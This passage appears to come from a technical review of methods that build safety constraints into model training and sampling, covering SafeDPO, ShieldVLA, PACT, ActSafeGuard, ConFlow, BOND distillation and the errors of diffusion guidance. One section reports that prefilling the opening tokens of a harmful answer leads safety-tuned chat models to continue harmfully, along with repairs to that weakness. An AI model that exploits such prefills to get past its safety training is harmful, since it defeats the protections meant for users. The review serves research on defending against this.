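Ordinary DPO then runs on the resulting preference pairs. The swapping rule follows from the hard constraint described earlier, which gives every unsafe answer a score of minus infinity. Any safe answer therefore ranks above any unsafe one, however helpful the unsafe one is, and the swaps produce this ordering.

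SafeDPO also adds a margin Δ when a pair contains one safe and one unsafe answer, so training pushes their probabilities further apart. *BSO* (2026), a later paper on safety training, describes this margin as a heuristic. Kim and colleagues prove that it leaves the ideal solution unchanged, because the ideal gap between a safe and an unsafe answer is already infinite and subtracting a finite number makes no difference. Real training stops long before the gap becomes infinite, so Δ can affect how wide the gap gets.

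Kim and colleagues tested the method on XSTest, which has 200 unsafe prompts and 250 harmless ones. Some of the harmless prompts, such as a question about killing someone in a video game, resemble dangerous requests.

| Training method | Harmless prompts refused, fully or partly | Harmless answers to unsafe prompts |
|---|---|---|
| DPO for helpfulness | 0% | 14.5% |
| DPO, dropping pairs with an unsafe preferred answer | 0.4% | 26.5% |
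| Safe RLHF | 3.2% | 84.5% |
| SafeDPO | 12.4% | 100% |

Dropping the bad pairs alone does little for safety, so most of the gain comes from training the model to prefer safe answers to unsafe ones. The perfect score calls for some caution, since a model that fails on 1% of unsafe prompts would still pass all 200 about one time in eight. SafeDPO also refused about four times as many harmless prompts as Safe RLHF. In a human evaluation on 100 questions, the two methods were nearly equal in safety (0.943 for SafeDPO and 0.932 for Safe RLHF) and in helpfulness (0.499 and 0.497).

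The theory behind SafeDPO also weakens one of the claims for fine-tuning, because it relies on the same coverage condition as steering. It assumes that the starting model gives safe answers at least some minimum probability on every prompt, and its target only reweights that model's answers. Kim and colleagues consider this assumption mild because a refusal is always available, but a refusal may be a poor substitute for a useful safe answer.

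### Teaching robots which situations are recoverable

SafeVLA (2025) applies the Safe RLHF approach to robot models that turn images and instructions into movements. Reinforcement learning raises the expected task reward while keeping the expected total of collisions and other violations below a limit, and a multiplier again sets how heavily those violations count against the reward. Tayal and Nambi (2026), in *ShieldVLA*, object that the penalty affects the robot even where it is in no danger. This can make the robot overly cautious without preventing occasional serious violations.

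ShieldVLA (September 2026) instead tests whether the robot can still avoid a violation from its current state. It starts with a safety margin ℓ(s), which is positive when state s is safe and negative during a violation. The value of a state is the smallest margin the robot will reach if it acts as safely as possible from then on. A car one metre from a wall has a positive margin, but its value is negative if it is moving too fast to stop.

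A network called a safety critic learns this value from experience. For each state s and action a, its target is

Q(s, a) = (1 − γ) · ℓ(s) + γ · min{ℓ(s), value of the best next action},

where γ is slightly below 1. With γ close to 1, if the current margin is 3 and the best continuation has a value of −1, the result is about −1. Danger later in a movement therefore lowers the value of the actions that lead to it. Ordinary reinforcement learning adds up costs over time, so a long safe stretch can dilute one bad collision in the average.

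The critic's value for the robot model's intended action then determines the training objective in each situation. If the value is above a small threshold, training only improves task reward. If it is below, training only pushes the action in the direction that raises the critic's value. When Tayal and Nambi kept the same critic but used it as a penalty in every situation, success in a simulated navigation task fell from 54% to 33% and the safety cost rose from 6.9 to 7.8.

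To produce the margins, a vision-language model rates each camera frame on questions such as how close the nearest obstacle is and how much room the robot has to manoeuvre. A simple statistical model then converts these ratings into margins, using one label per run for whether anything unsafe happened. Neither the vision-language model nor the critic runs after training.

Success in the table means that the robot finished the task without any violation. Cost is the average total safety cost per run.

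| Simulated benchmark | Success, SafeVLA | Success, ShieldVLA | Cost, SafeVLA | Cost, ShieldVLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car avoiding obstacles | 0.22 | 0.32 | 2.66 | 1.30 |
| TurtleBot navigation | 0.34 | 0.54 | 14.6 | 6.90 |
| Household navigation | 0.59 | 0.68 | 1.82 | 1.44 |
| Household fetching | 0.34 | 0.49 | 8.98 | 5.50 |
| Franka arm reaching | 0.34 | 0.45 | 13.4 | 3.50 |

Tayal and Nambi report that ShieldVLA cut cumulative safety cost by 57% on average and raised the success rate by 0.13. The success figure matches their table, but the five cost reductions listed there range from 21% to 74% and average about 48%. ShieldVLA still does better than SafeVLA on every benchmark, though it completed fewer than half its runs safely on three of the five, and all the tests were in simulation. Its critic may not identify every recoverable state, because it learns from noisy ratings and has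 to visit states near the edge of safety to locate that edge. Tayal and Nambi acknowledge that this is difficult when unsafe events are very rare.

### Training guidance into a diffusion policy

*PACT*, a paper from June 2026 by Wu, Zhu and colleagues, connects fine-tuning to steering most directly. Its target is the base policy multiplied by exp(−Σλₖcₖ), where each cₖ is a differentiable safety cost. This is the tilted distribution that energy guidance tries to sample from. PACT instead trains the guidance into the weights:

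1. The robot acts with its current policy, and the program records its actions.
2. The program adds noise to those actions and asks the previous version of the policy to denoise them.
3. It estimates the finished action, computes the gradient of the safety costs there and shifts the denoising prediction in the direction that lowers them.
4. The new policy learns to make the shifted prediction itself.

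The costs depend on exact object positions, which a simulator can supply during training but a working robot would need extra sensors to measure. The trained policy needs only its usual inputs. This strongly supports the claim that fine-tuning can remove the need for the scorer. However, step 3 uses the same plug-in estimate as energy guidance and so has the same errors. PACT limits these errors by applying the gradient only near the end of denoising, where the estimate is most accurate.

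The program tightens the costs in stages. Five stages at a fifth of the full strength multiply to the same tilt as one stage at full strength, since exp(−λc/5)⁵ = exp(−λc). In practice, training at full strength from the start pushed the robot into situations it had never encountered, and it lost the ability to do its tasks. The method has no task reward that could have restored those skills.

Wu and colleagues tested PACT on seven simulated two-armed tasks with four base policies, including π0.5, the robot model used in the steering experiments described earlier.

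| Base policy | Success before | Success after | Safe runs before | Safe runs after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion Policy | 45% | 73% | 41% | 65% |
| 3D Diffusion Policy | 27% | 43% | 32% | 41% |
| RDT-1B | 56% | 79% | 36% | 62% |
| π0.5 | 56% | 81% | 37% | 62% |

The paper's headline figures are a 31.0% reduction in safety violations and a 30.7% improvement in task success, while its table shows average gains of 21 percentage points in safe runs and 23 in success. Safety and success improved together partly because some mistakes that break the safety rules, such as a misaligned grip, also ruin the task. In tests with real robots handling eggs, nails, water and computer parts, the safe rate rose by 36.0% and task progress by 36.8%. But more than a third of simulated runs still broke a safety rule after training, and Wu and colleagues describe the method as a way to reduce risk rather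 than a formal guarantee.

### Average limits and rare failures

Critics object that most constrained training limits the average cost of a model's answers when it should limit the cost of each one. Dai and colleagues begin with the rule that every answer must have a cost of zero or less, then replace it with a limit on the average because reinforcement learning can't easily enforce the original. Suppose 99 answers each have a cost of −1 and one has a cost of 50. The average is −0.49, so the model meets a limit of zero despite one very harmful answer. Negative costs make this worse, because each harmless answer offsets part of a harmful one's cost. A larger d makes the limit stricter, but it still applies only to the average.

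Two methods address this objection. SafeDPO is designed to give unsafe answers zero probability, and ShieldVLA scores a state by the worst moment ahead. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* describes two other limits for language models, both proposed by Chittepu and colleagues. HC-RLHF (2025) replaces the average limit with a safety guarantee that must hold with high confidence. It uses the Seldonian framework, in which an algorithm has to show from data that a safety condition probably holds before it returns a solution. RAD (2026) constrains the whole distribution of costs. In the simplest version, the trained model may not exceed any cost level more often than a reference model does. If the reference model never produced an answer with a cost of 50, the model in the example would fail this condition.

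A confidence requirement protects against a training sample that looked safe by chance, and a limit on the distribution addresses bad outcomes in the tail that a good average can hide. Both methods still depend on the cost model. They also need examples of rare failures to measure how often they occur, and a test of ten thousand answers will probably miss a failure that happens once in a million.

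### Safety in the first few words

A more specific objection is that safety training may change little beyond the start of an answer. Qi and colleagues compared Llama-2-7B-Chat with its base model on 330 harmful instructions. The chat model began 96.1% of its answers with "I cannot" or "I apologize". When they made the base model start with "I apologize, but I cannot", its harmful answers fell from 68.6% to 2.1% without any safety training. They also found that the KL divergence between the two models on harmful answers was much larger at the first few tokens than later.

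An answer's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so training can make a harmful answer very unlikely by lowering the probability of its first token while leaving the rest close to 1. The model may then continue a harmful answer that has already been started. Given the first five tokens of a harmful answer, the chat model continued harmfully 42.1% of the time, and given forty, it did so 57.0% of the time.

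Qi and colleagues suggest that the way models are trained encourages safety fine-tuning to act mainly on the first few tokens of a response. People don't naturally write training examples that start explaining how to build a bomb and then refuse. In reinforcement learning, a model that consistently opens with a refusal is rarely penalised for what it would write after a harmful opening.

There is also a mathematical reason, which *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (Lyu, Cai and colleagues, 2026) develops into a theorem. Supervised training pushes up the correct next token's score in proportion to 1 − p, where p is the probability the model already gives that token. After "I cannot", even a base model finds the rest of a refusal fairly predictable. A token with a probability of 0.05 gets a push of 0.95, while one at 0.98 gets only 0.02, so most of the learning happens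 at the start. The theorem assumes that later tokens are almost certain, but in the models Lyu and colleagues measured, their probabilities levelled off nearer 0.5, so the effect is weaker in practice.

The proposed fix trains the model to refuse even after it has begun a harmful answer. Qi and colleagues took 256 harmful requests, each paired with a harmful answer and a refusal. Half the time, the model was given only the request and learned to refuse. Otherwise it was also given between 1 and 100 tokens of the harmful answer and learned to break off and refuse. Ordinary instructions in the training mix preserved its other abilities. The rate of harmful continuations after forty tokens of a harmful answer fell from 57.0% to 4.5%, while the model's win rate on a general helpfulness test dropped slightly, from 51.8% to 49.5%.

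Later tests show that the repair helps but weakens further into an answer. *Any-Depth Alignment* (Zhang, Estornell and colleagues, 2025) started answers with 500 harmful tokens, far more than the repair had trained on. Across four sets of prompts, a repaired version of Google's Gemma-2-9B refused to continue between 47% and 61% of the time, while the unrepaired version refused at most 1.3% of the time. Lyu and colleagues also found that the repair carried over only partly to harmful text that appeared later in an answer rather than at the beginning.

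The weights may contain more safety knowledge than the model uses. Zhang and colleagues took unfinished answers, inserted the marker that opens the assistant's turn, and read the model's internal activations at that marker. From these activations, a simple classifier could separate harmful from harmless answers with more than 99.5% accuracy. The fine-tuned models could evidently represent the harm in what they were writing, but they didn't stop under ordinary sampling.

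Newer training methods try to extend safety further into the answer. *Improving LLM Safety Alignment with Dual-Objective Optimization* (2025) trains models to refuse even after a partly unsafe answer and removes harmful knowledge from them. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) reports that training in stages suppressed unsafe tokens about three times as strongly as standard DPO, with its measure of suppression between positions 20 and 100 rising from 3.3 to 9.0. In *ShallowDefend* (2026), the model writes an assessment, then a decision, then its reply. Training changed its behaviour throughout the assessment, most of all near the decision. However, the decision is still a weak point, because overwriting it made the reply safer or less safe. *Beyond Safe Data* (2026) reviews the wider evidence and calls deep alignment an open challenge.

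*Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (Ri, Panigrahi and Arora, 2026) reports that models that reason before answering usually settle early on whether to refuse, even though they have time to reconsider. The study tested four openly released models, including OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B and Alibaba's Qwen3-8B. A simple classifier predicted whether a model would eventually refuse from its internal state at the first token of its reasoning, with up to 88% balanced accuracy. After the first fifth of the reasoning, the outcome rarely changed. About 74% of the apparent changes of mind in the text came after the outcome was settled.

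An early decision can still be a good one, because the model has already read the whole request by then. This partly supports the claim that a fine-tuned model can aim for a safe answer from the start. But turning reasoning on didn't consistently improve safety. For each model, it reduced either harmful answers or refusals of harmless requests, never both. Ri and colleagues also tested several training methods meant to encourage more careful thought about safety, and these mostly made the models refuse more requests, including harmless ones.

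## The case for training with the constraint in place

Fine-tuning makes unsafe outputs rarer but doesn't enforce a limit. A correction during sampling can enforce one, but it interferes with a model trained without it. Some researchers therefore apply the same correction during both training and sampling, so that the model learns to work with it.

Proponents of training with the constraint in place mainly object that correcting outputs only at deployment can give the model inputs unlike those it was trained on. A diffusion or flow model is trained only on demonstrations mixed with noise. If a program projects a half-finished plan out of a forbidden region, the network's next input may look like nothing in its training data, and its next prediction may be poor. A corrected plan may also leave the robot's arm somewhere that no demonstration went, which can create the same problem.

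### Shortening each step at the boundary

Ma, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *ActSafeGuard*, a paper from September 2026, build the correction into a flow model for robot movements. At each of the N sampling steps, the program would normally change the plan by d = v/N, where v is the predicted velocity. ActSafeGuard first calculates how much of that change fits inside the limits:

share = the smaller of 1 and the lowest value of (room left before a limit) / (proposed movement towards that limit).

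The method then multiplies the whole change by the largest share that keeps every joint within its limit. Suppose one joint is at 0.8 radians with a limit of 1.0, and the network proposes moving it by 0.5 and a second joint by 0.3. Only 40% of the first movement fits, so the joints move by 0.2 and 0.12. If the starting noise is inside the limits, every later version of the plan is too, including the finished one.

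The same shortening happens in training, and the gradient passes through it. If the demonstration moved the second joint by 0.2 in the example, training teaches the network to ask for more movement in the second joint and less in the first. In symbols, a small change in d changes the shortened step by

share × (I − d·aᵀ/(aᵀd)),

where I is the identity matrix and a points straight out through the limit. Multiplying this matrix by d gives zero, because a longer step in the same direction would stop at the same point on the boundary. The network can therefore learn to turn its step along the boundary. For the same reason, training gives it no incentive to shorten a step that is too long, so the safeguard has to stay in place when the robot is working.

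### Results with two robot models

Ma and colleagues tested the method on four simulated tasks for a two-armed robot, with 300 demonstrations and 100 test runs per task. They used both π0.5, the robot model from the earlier experiments, and Fast-WAM, which also learns to predict video during training. They set each joint's position limits to the lowest and highest values in the demonstrations, so every demonstration obeyed them.

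After training on these demonstrations alone, only 51.4% of π0.5's steps and 23.0% of Fast-WAM's stayed within the limits. This is good evidence that safe examples don't enforce a rule, but weaker evidence that the violations were dangerous. Several of the limits are zero when rounded to three decimal places, so a joint that drifts a thousandth of a radian past one counts as a violation. The unconstrained models also still completed most of their tasks.

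The next table adds limits on how far each joint may move between consecutive positions.

| Method | Task success, π0.5 | Task success, Fast-WAM | Steps within limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| No enforcement | 75.25% | 83.25% | 48.1% and 20.0% |
| Projection at each sampling step | 76.25% | 75.50% | 100% |
| Clipping the finished plan | 76.75% | 81.75% | 100% |
| ActSafeGuard | 81.50% | 83.00% | 100% |

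(The paper's appendix swaps the Fast-WAM results for the two sets of limits, which changes them by up to about two points.)

All three corrections kept every step within the limits, including the two that were not used in training. The guarantee therefore comes from the correction itself, and training with it can improve only how well the robot does its task. The improvement is fairly clear for π0.5. For Fast-WAM, ActSafeGuard's lead over clipping is small enough that it could be due to chance.

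The mismatch also did less damage than the argument implies. Projection lowered Fast-WAM's average success by almost eight points, but neither projection nor clipping lowered π0.5's. Small adjustments easily satisfy these limits, though, and rerouting the arm around an obstacle might do more harm.

The gradient used in training can also matter a great deal. Ma and colleagues kept the shortening in training but treated the share as a fixed number when they computed gradients. π0.5's success rate fell from 98% to 3% on placing a shoe with both kinds of limits, but only from 97% to 95% on placing an empty cup with position limits alone. Plain clipping after ordinary training had achieved 90% on the shoe task, so training with the constraint but the wrong gradient was far worse there than leaving the constraint out of training.

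The two tasks had different limits, so it's unclear whether the task or the limits caused the difference. One possible reason is that ActSafeGuard treats each joint's path as a unit when it applies movement limits. If one position has little room to move, ActSafeGuard reduces the change to all 50 planned positions of that joint.

GaugeFlow, which also trains with the constraint, did no better than clipping. It converts the allowed region into a ball and trains the model in the new coordinates. With position limits alone, it averaged 75.0% with π0.5 and 77.25% with Fast-WAM, while ActSafeGuard averaged 80.25% and 82.0%. Ma and colleagues suggest that the change of coordinates disrupts what the model had already learned.

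ActSafeGuard also ran on a physical robot, with five runs per task. It succeeded every time at putting a cube in a cup and at guiding a ball along an L-shaped track, while the unconstrained model failed once with the ball. Someone still has to write the limits in a form that lets the program calculate where a step would cross them.

### Learning from yes-or-no answers

Often no such formula exists. A collision checker can tell whether a given arm position touches a bottle, but it doesn't describe the full set of safe positions. Ma, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Safe Flow-Matching Robot Policies from Binary Feasibility Oracles*, a follow-up from October, need only the checker's yes-or-no answers:

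1. The program tests evenly spaced points along the proposed step.
2. If one is unsafe, the program repeatedly halves the gap between it and the last safe point, and stops the step at the last point that passes.
3. During training, it also tests pairs of points on opposite sides of the boundary. Each pair with one safe and one unsafe point shows roughly which way is out, and the program averages these directions.
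4. It uses the average in place of a in the gradient formula above.

In the test, π0.5 had to move a bottle past another bottle in simulation, with 30 runs per version.

| Version | Successes | Safe steps | Seconds per plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary π0.5 | 13 of 30 | 78.25% | 0.071 |
| π0.5 starting near the arm's current position | 0 of 30 | 94.12% | 0.076 |
| Safeguard, gradient blocked | 8 of 30 | 100% | 1.808 |
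| Safeguard with gradient | 11 of 30 | 100% | 1.345 |

The improvement in safety is large, but the difference in successes with and without the gradient is small enough to be due to chance. The second row matters because the safeguard needs a safe starting point, which the program finds near the arm's current position. The ordinary model performed very badly when started this way, so the safeguard seems to have made up for most of the harm caused by its own starting requirement. Producing a plan with the safeguard also took about 19 times as long.

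The checker used exact scene data from the simulator, which a working robot wouldn't have. It can also miss an obstacle that fits between two tested points. The safeguard only shortens steps, so it can't steer around an obstacle. Ma and colleagues train the model on straight lines from the starting noise to the demonstration. When a line passes through an obstacle, the model is trained to imitate a path that the safeguard blocks.

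### Adding the penalty to the training target

Chen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *ConFlow*, a paper from July 2026, put the safety gradient into what the network learns to predict. A flow model normally learns the velocity from a noisy path to a demonstration. When a demonstration contains a collision, ConFlow adds a push that separates the robots:

training target = usual velocity + λ × (gradient that increases the distance between the robots).

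Safe demonstrations keep the usual target. ConFlow also starts from smooth random curves with the correct endpoints, whereas an ordinary flow model starts from independent noise at each point.

In the experiment, two simulated robots swapped places on a flat surface. About 30% of the 10,000 training examples contained collisions. Without guidance at run time, 1.6% of ConFlow's paths collided, compared with 3.1% for an ordinary flow model trained on safe examples. With guidance, the rates were 0.4% and 2.0%. Chen and colleagues generated 256 paths for each setting, so these rates amount to about four collisions versus eight without guidance, and one versus five with it. The difference is encouraging, but there were too few collisions to establish its size.

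Neither change helped much by itself. Starting from smooth curves but training only on safe examples gave a collision rate of 4.3%, higher than the ordinary model's. Using the colliding examples but starting from ordinary noise gave 2.9%. Adding the colliding examples to ordinary training raised the rate to 5.5%, because the model learned to imitate them. ConFlow still imposes only a soft constraint, but the results suggest that guidance works better on a model trained with the same penalty.

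### Training a denoiser for later tilts

A developer can also prepare a model for steering without fixing the strength in advance. *Internal Guidance as a Sampling Method for Tilted Diffusion Models* (McDonald and Bartlett, 2026) shows how to do this for outputs written as lists of +1s and −1s. The method changes the input to the denoiser, the network that estimates the average clean output behind a noisy one. Guidance usually changes the network's estimate instead, by adding a correction that in practice is itself only an estimate.

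Let the noisy input be u = a·x + √(1−a²)·noise, where x is the clean output. Given u, the probability of each x is proportional to

p(x) · exp(−‖u − a·x‖² / (2(1−a²))).

Expanding the square produces a term in ‖u‖², one in u·x and one in ‖x‖². The first is the same for every x. So is the last, because a list of +1s and −1s always has the same length. What remains is p(x) · exp(b·u·x), with b = a/(1−a²). Now tilt the base distribution by exp(τ·v·x), which favours outputs that match a chosen list v. The probability becomes proportional to

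p(x) · exp(b·(u + τv/b)·x).

This is the original expression with u shifted by τv/b. A perfect denoiser for the base model therefore gives the exact answer for the tilted model if given the shifted input.

Most rules can't be written as a weighted sum of an output's entries. McDonald and Bartlett handle this by adding an entry to each training example, +1 if the example meets the rule and −1 if it doesn't. The program can then favour outputs that meet the rule by raising that entry, at any strength τ the operator chooses.

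A strong tilt produces inputs with one very large entry, which ordinary training does not include, so the mismatch between training and use arises again. McDonald and Bartlett therefore rescale the entries at random during training, often enlarging the extra one, so the network learns to handle such inputs.

They tested the method on small problems where they could calculate the right answer. For 9×9 Sudoku, 5% of the training grids were valid. A strength of 3 multiplies the odds of a valid grid by e⁶, or about 403, which should raise the valid share to about 95%, but the trained network reached 87%. In another version, validity levelled off near 60% although the network's extra entry indicated a much higher rate, which would have misled an operator who relied on that entry to judge safety.

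On 4×4 Sudoku, a sampler with the exact denoiser produced all 288 valid grids about equally often. The trained network, which only approximates that denoiser, produced 287 and favoured some over others. The rule also has to be in the training labels, so a new rule generally requires retraining. McDonald and Bartlett did not test a safety rule or a large model.

### Distilling best-of-N into a language model

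For text, the most common way to combine the two approaches is distillation, which trains a model to imitate the outputs of a steered one. PACT, described in the previous section, does something similar for robots. The aim is to do the steering once, during training, rather than every time the model generates an output.

In *BOND* (2024), Sessa, Dadashi and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained a model to imitate best-of-N sampling. As shown earlier, if we ignore repeated answers, best-of-N multiplies an answer's probability by N·u^(N−1), where u is the share of the base model's answers that score no higher. This equals N·exp((N−1)·log u), so best-of-N samples from a tilted distribution with log u as the score and β = 1/(N−1). An answer in the middle of the ranking keeps half its probability when N is 4 and about one two-thousandth when N is 16.

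A larger N therefore tilts the model more strongly towards highly ranked answers. Training directly for a large N takes a lot of compute and is sensitive to errors in the ranking, so Sessa and colleagues use repeated rounds of best-of-two. Taking the best of two answers from a best-of-two model is the same as taking the best of four from the original, and ten perfect rounds would match best-of-1,024. In the practical version, each training step draws two answers from a slowly updated copy of the model and one from the model itself. Training teaches the model to imitate the better of the copy's two answers, and penalises the model's own answer if it scores below both.

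The trained model generates one draft per answer, whereas best-of-N generates N. On Gemma 7B, an open Google model, the method gave more reward for a given divergence than standard reinforcement learning did at any of the four strengths tested. Google used the method to train the Gemma 1.1 models.

After distillation, the operator can no longer change N for a risky request or replace the scorer without retraining. Keeping several versions from different points in training would restore some choice of strength. The distilled model also has to generalize to new prompts, whereas best-of-N scores the actual drafts each time. *An Energy-Based Perspective on Machine Learning*, a survey from November 2026, notes that one round of distillation makes the model only as good as best-of-N from the base model.

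### Recent experiments with distilled steering

In some newer results, the trained model outperforms the sampling method it was trained to copy. *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation* (2026) distils power sampling, which favours answers the base model already rates as likely. At a lower temperature, the distilled model was more accurate than the base model with power sampling. The best results came from changing both the weights and the sampling.

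Lu, Chaudhury and colleagues (2026), in *Activation-Conditioned Self-Distillation*, distil activation steering, which adds a fixed vector to a model's internal activations. They compute the vector from the difference between the model's short correct solutions and all its other attempts. A frozen copy of the model with the vector added acts as the teacher. The student writes its own solution and learns to match the teacher's next-token probabilities at each token. After training, only the student runs, without the vector.

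Average accuracy on four mathematics tests rose for all five models tested, including from 63.3% to 68.0% for Qwen3-8B. When a random or reversed vector replaced the original, accuracy fell as training went on, so the gain depends on the direction of steering. In a coding experiment, preparation and training took 79 processor-hours, compared with 101 for a standard reinforcement-learning method, though the 79 hours exclude the search for the best layer and strength. Each training run uses a single fixed vector, layer and strength.

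This line of research warrants caution. *Does self-distillation improve reasoning?* (2026) re-examined two related methods, in which the teacher gets extra information such as a correct solution, and found their gains weaker than reported. For one method, the same coding problems had been used for both training and testing. The study did not cover Lu and colleagues' method, but they had compared it mainly with one of these two.

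All these experiments measure reasoning, so they are only indirect evidence of how distillation would affect safety. Lu and colleagues mention a safety version, SafeSteer, which builds a refusing teacher from the difference between activations on harmful and harmless instructions, then trains the student only on selected safety tokens.

### Training a language model for best-of-N

The closest match for ActSafeGuard in text is *Inference-Aware Fine-Tuning for Best-of-N Sampling in Large Language Models* (2024), which keeps best-of-N at sampling time and trains the model for it by applying the training objective to the answer that best-of-N selects. According to *An Energy-Based Perspective on Machine Learning*, the supervised version raises both the probability of expert answers and their chance of beating the model's other drafts. It also lowers the probability of answers that best-of-N already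 selects, which prevents overfitting.

This takes more compute than ordinary fine-tuning because each update needs N new answers. The 2024 paper reduces the compute by distilling an approximate best-of-N model and sampling from that during training. After training, the operator still has to generate N drafts per answer, and depends on the selection step more than before. Since the objective scores only the selected answer, the individual drafts could get worse, which would matter if someone ran the model without the scorer.

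## Whether steering keeps the base model's distribution

*Diffusion Steering via Adaptive Reward Estimation and Resampling* (2026) shows that exact tilting reaches a target average score with the smallest possible KL divergence from the base model, provided the tilt is no stronger than needed. Outputs with equal scores also keep their relative probabilities, as in the example with three answers. But practical samplers only approximate the tilt, and in several cases researchers have worked out which distribution the samplers draw from instead.

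### The shortcut in diffusion guidance

Let t run from 0 (pure noise) to 1 (finished output), and write X_t for the array at time t. To sample from the tilt, the program has to add to each step a multiple of

∇ log E[exp(λr(X₁)) | X_t],

where λ is the steering strength. Since this average is too costly to compute at every step, practical methods use the plug-in estimate described earlier, which scores one or a few guesses of the finished output.

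Dandapanthula and Boffi (2026), in *Are we really tilting?*, a paper from June 2026, calculated what this estimate does in a case simple enough to solve exactly. Suppose each output is a single number, and the base model's outputs form a bell curve with centre μ and variance 1. The score is −(x − a)², which is highest at a target a. The exact tilt is then proportional to

exp(−(x − μ)²/2 − λ(x − a)²).

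This is another bell curve, with variance 1/(1 + 2λ) and a centre 2λ/(1 + 2λ) of the way from μ to a. Steering with one random guess per step gives a variance of e^(−2λ) instead and moves the centre further.

| Strength | Variance, exact tilt | Variance, one guess | Distance moved towards the target, exact tilt | Distance moved, one guess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| λ = 1 | 0.33 | 0.14 | 0.67 | 1.08 |
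| λ = 3 | 0.14 | 0.0025 | 0.86 | 1.26 |

At λ = 1, the steered outputs vary too little and their average overshoots the target. At λ = 3, the average overshoots further, and the variance is less than a fiftieth of what it should be. As λ increases beyond that, the overshoot slowly shrinks, but the outputs keep getting more alike. Dandapanthula and Boffi call this reward hacking, although the scorer in this example has no errors to exploit.

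The program averages in the wrong place. With a single guess, the logarithm and the exponential cancel, so over many small steps the program follows the gradient of the average score. This shortcut also over-steered in the two-token example. Suppose that, given X_t, the finished output has mean m and variance s². The exact correction is the gradient of −λ(m − a)²/(1 + 2λs²), while the shortcut uses the gradient of −λ(m − a)², which is too strong by a factor of 1 + 2λs². At λ = 1, the push is three times as strong as it should be at the start, when s² is 1, twice as strong halfway through, when s² is 0.5, and correct only at the end, when s² is 0.

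Many image methods, such as diffusion posterior sampling (DPS), score the average finished output instead of a random one. In this example, that gives the same push, because the two scores differ only by a constant. *ReGuidance* (Karan, Shah and Chen, 2025) also shows that DPS does not sample from the tilted distribution even when the base model's distribution is a bell curve.

Taking more guesses helps little. Dandapanthula and Boffi prove that k guesses can shift the result by at most a constant times √(log k). Doubling that limit requires raising k to its fourth power, for example from 8 to 4,096.

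Their remedy, reward damping, divides the strength by the excess factor:

λ_t = λ/(1 + 2λs_t²),

where s_t² is the remaining variance at time t. This makes the guidance exact for a bell curve with the same variance in every direction, and it needs no extra guesses. Simply lowering λ doesn't work as well. A constant strength of 0.55 would give the right variance for the λ = 1 example, but it would still move the centre 77% of the way to the target, when it should move 67%. For a real image model, nobody knows the right variance, so the operator has to tune it by hand.

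### Choosing between separate groups of outputs

A real model produces many distinct kinds of output, or modes, whereas a bell curve has only one. Dandapanthula and Boffi's second example has two equally likely modes, one on each side of zero. Only outputs below zero receive a penalty, R. The exact tilt puts a share 1/(1 + e^(−λR)) of outputs in the right-hand mode, which is 99.3% when λR is 5.

Gradient guidance leaves that share at 50%, however large the penalty and however many guesses the program makes. A yes-or-no penalty is flat on both sides of the boundary, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere and guidance has no effect. Best-of-n does much better because it compares finished outputs. It picks the wrong mode only when all n drafts are in that mode, so the share in the right mode is 1 − 2^(−n). In a simulation, this share was 74.0% with two drafts, 93.1% with four and 99.6% with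 eight.

Best-of-n still differs from the tilt because, as n grows, it removes the penalised mode entirely, while a tilt of fixed strength always leaves some of it. That may be an advantage for safety. But the formula holds only if the two modes are equally likely. If only one output in a thousand were safe, eight drafts would almost never include a safe one.

Guidance did shift outputs towards the better mode when Dandapanthula and Boffi replaced the yes-or-no penalty with a smooth bump, which gave it a slope to follow. But guidance can still be much too weak, even with a smooth score. They trained a small model on points spread evenly over the filled squares of a checkerboard, then steered it towards one spot. The total variance of the outputs should have been 0.46, but it was 1.93 with one guess per step and 1.40 with eight. Guidance therefore left the outputs too spread out across many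 modes, although it made them too similar within a single mode.

They also tested both remedies on FLUX.1-dev, an image model with 12 billion parameters. When they rewarded brightness in one corner of a picture of a welder, ordinary guidance removed the welder, while damped guidance kept him and still brightened the corner. When they rewarded blueness, ordinary guidance washed the orange out of a fox's fur, but damped guidance preserved it. These examples look persuasive, but each condition had only four images, and the strengths varied between conditions.

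One test used a prompt for a diner with a neon sign reading "ECLIPSE". A vision-language model scored each image by its probability of answering "yes" when asked whether the word was clearly visible. The table shows the average score over 20 images for each method.

| Method | One image | Best of 4 | Best of 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No guidance | 0.781 | 0.885 | 0.904 |
| Guidance, one guess | 0.626 | 0.840 | 0.901 |
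| Guidance, eight guesses | 0.776 | 0.881 | 0.910 |
| Damped guidance | 0.826 | 0.887 | 0.914 |

Ordinary guidance seems to have lowered the score it was meant to raise. Damping the guidance fixed this, but its improvement over no guidance is within the margin of error. With sixteen drafts, the choice of guidance made little difference.

### Exact classifiers at high strength

With a perfect classifier for noisy images, classifier guidance needs no plug-in estimate and samples exactly from the intended distribution at a scale of 1. *What does guidance do?* (Chidambaram, Gatmiry and colleagues, 2024) proves that guidance fails to sample from the intended distribution at the larger scales developers usually want.

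Their example has two classes that never overlap, so every finished output belongs to one class with certainty. Raising a probability of 1 to any power leaves it at 1, so the tilted distribution is the same at every scale above zero. But as the scale grows, guided outputs cluster near the edge of the wanted class farthest from the other class, and they become less varied. This happens because multiplying the classifier's gradient by the scale at each noise level isn't the same as tilting the clean outputs and then adding noise.

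With a safety classifier, such guidance might favour images that look as unlike the forbidden ones as possible over equally safe images that look more ordinary. Chidambaram and colleagues also explain why very strong guidance distorts images. On its way to the edge, the sampling path swings out into regions that rarely came up in the base model's training, then comes back. They construct cases in which, at a large enough guidance scale, even a tiny error in the model's predictions there stops the path from returning. They suggest using the largest scale at which the path doesn't swing out and back.

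### When exact tilting is computationally hard

Better estimates can reduce these errors, but no efficient method can remove them for every score. *Steering diffusion models with quadratic rewards* (Moitra, Risteski and Rohatgi, 2026) examines which scores allow efficient sampling from the tilted distribution when a program can query a perfect diffusion model.

Linear scores, which are weighted sums of the output's entries, are easy to handle because the program can query the base model at a shifted input, much as in McDonald and Bartlett's method. *The tractability landscape of diffusion alignment*, a follow-up by Moitra and colleagues from May 2026, extends this to any convex score that depends on only a few directions in the output. A convex function curves upwards, so a set of tangent planes can approximate it from below. The method combines one linear tilt for each plane, then corrects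 the remaining error with rejection sampling. The running time grows exponentially with the number of directions, but only polynomially with the size of the output.

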